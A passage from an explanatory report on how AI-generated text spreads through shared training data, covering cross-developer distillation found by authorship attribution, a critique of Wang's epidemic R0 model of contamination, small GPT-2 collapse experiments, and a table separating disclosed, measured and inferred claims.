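Shared datasets can spread one model's mistakes and habits to several developers' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped generate. The model's developers therefore depend on decisions by at least three other companies, and a fault in the Qwen or DeepSeek output could reach every model trained on the dataset.

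Developers may also train on a competitor's output without permission. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could identify who or what had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized most texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but attributed nearly every text from the newer Kimi K3 to Claude. It did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and attributed most texts from Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.7 to GPT. The paper cites a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and reports by Anthropic that Moonshot and Zhipu ran campaigns to collect Claude's output.

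These mistakes suggest that the models' styles have become more alike. They don't show that Kimi K3 lost any knowledge, and training on a stronger model's answers may well have improved it. But a corpus with text from five developers' models is less varied than it appears if several of those models learned from the same one.

Wang's epidemic model is meant to describe this whole network. In the model, contamination persists when R₀ is above 1. Besides the main scenario, Wang calculated R₀ for an optimistic one (1.10) and a pessimistic one (6.63). When Wang varied the inputs over wide ranges, 98.2% of the combinations gave an R₀ above 1.

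That percentage depends entirely on the ranges Wang chose, and the inputs are rough. Wang estimated how fast AI text contaminates data from six measurements of its prevalence between 2023 and 2025. Wang calculated the cleaning rate by multiplying a detection rate of about 85% by the share of platforms that use detection, roughly 12%, and treated the result as a monthly rate, although neither number is a monthly figure. In the optimistic scenario, raising the cleaning rate from 0.20 to 0.25 would bring R₀ below 1.

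Even with better estimates, Wang's model would assume that AI text causes harm instead of demonstrating it. Wang counts a dataset as contaminated once its synthetic share is high enough to measurably harm a model trained on it, but the calibration uses figures for how common AI text is. Nobody knows what share is harmful, and it could be very high for good rewrites and low for spam. Wang's model can still illustrate how AI text might persist. Wang describes the calibration as illustrative and says it does not measure the real R₀.

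Wang also ran small experiments with GPT-2. In chains of models trained on synthetic text, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.68 to 0.38. In 1,088 further runs, Wang compared synthetic data from one model with the same amount from several. Using several models lowered perplexity by about 2 points when all the data were synthetic, which is close to what chance could produce. It made no difference when half the data were real. In these tests, the amount of human text mattered more than the number of models that wrote the rest.

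### What the claims rest on

A catastrophic rise in average error looks unlikely for developers who keep their human data and test the data they add. A slow loss of rare knowledge is plausible, but its size in frontier models is unknown. The table separates what developers have disclosed, what researchers have measured in smaller experiments, and what researchers infer.

| Claim about frontier training | Basis | Missing evidence |
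|---|---|---|
| Developers train on output from their own earlier models | Disclosure | The share in leading closed models |
| Some developers filter machine-made web text | Disclosure | How much the filters miss or wrongly remove |
| Targeted synthetic data improve particular skills | Small experiments, plus Nvidia's tests on partly trained models | Effects on knowledge outside the target |
| A moderate share of good rewrites lowers average error | Small experiments | Results over several generations |
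| Average error will not grow without limit | Inference from proofs, small experiments and disclosed practice | A comparison with clean data at scale |
| AI text is eroding rare knowledge | Inference from small experiments | Tests of rare facts in successive frontier models |
| Low-resource languages will suffer first | Inference, with one preliminary GPT-2 measurement | Models retrained in those languages |
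| Contamination will persist across developers | Inference from a model with rough inputs | Measured rates of spread and cleaning |

Developers could test for one sign of model collapse, the loss of rare facts, without training a second frontier model. They could collect facts from pages archived before 2022, group them by how many pages mention each one, and test every new model on the same questions. This would show whether recall of the rarest facts was stalling or falling while recall of common facts improved, a pattern that average scores can hide. Such a pattern would justify further investigation, but it would not prove that AI text was the cause, since stricter filters or a change in the data mixture could have the same effect.
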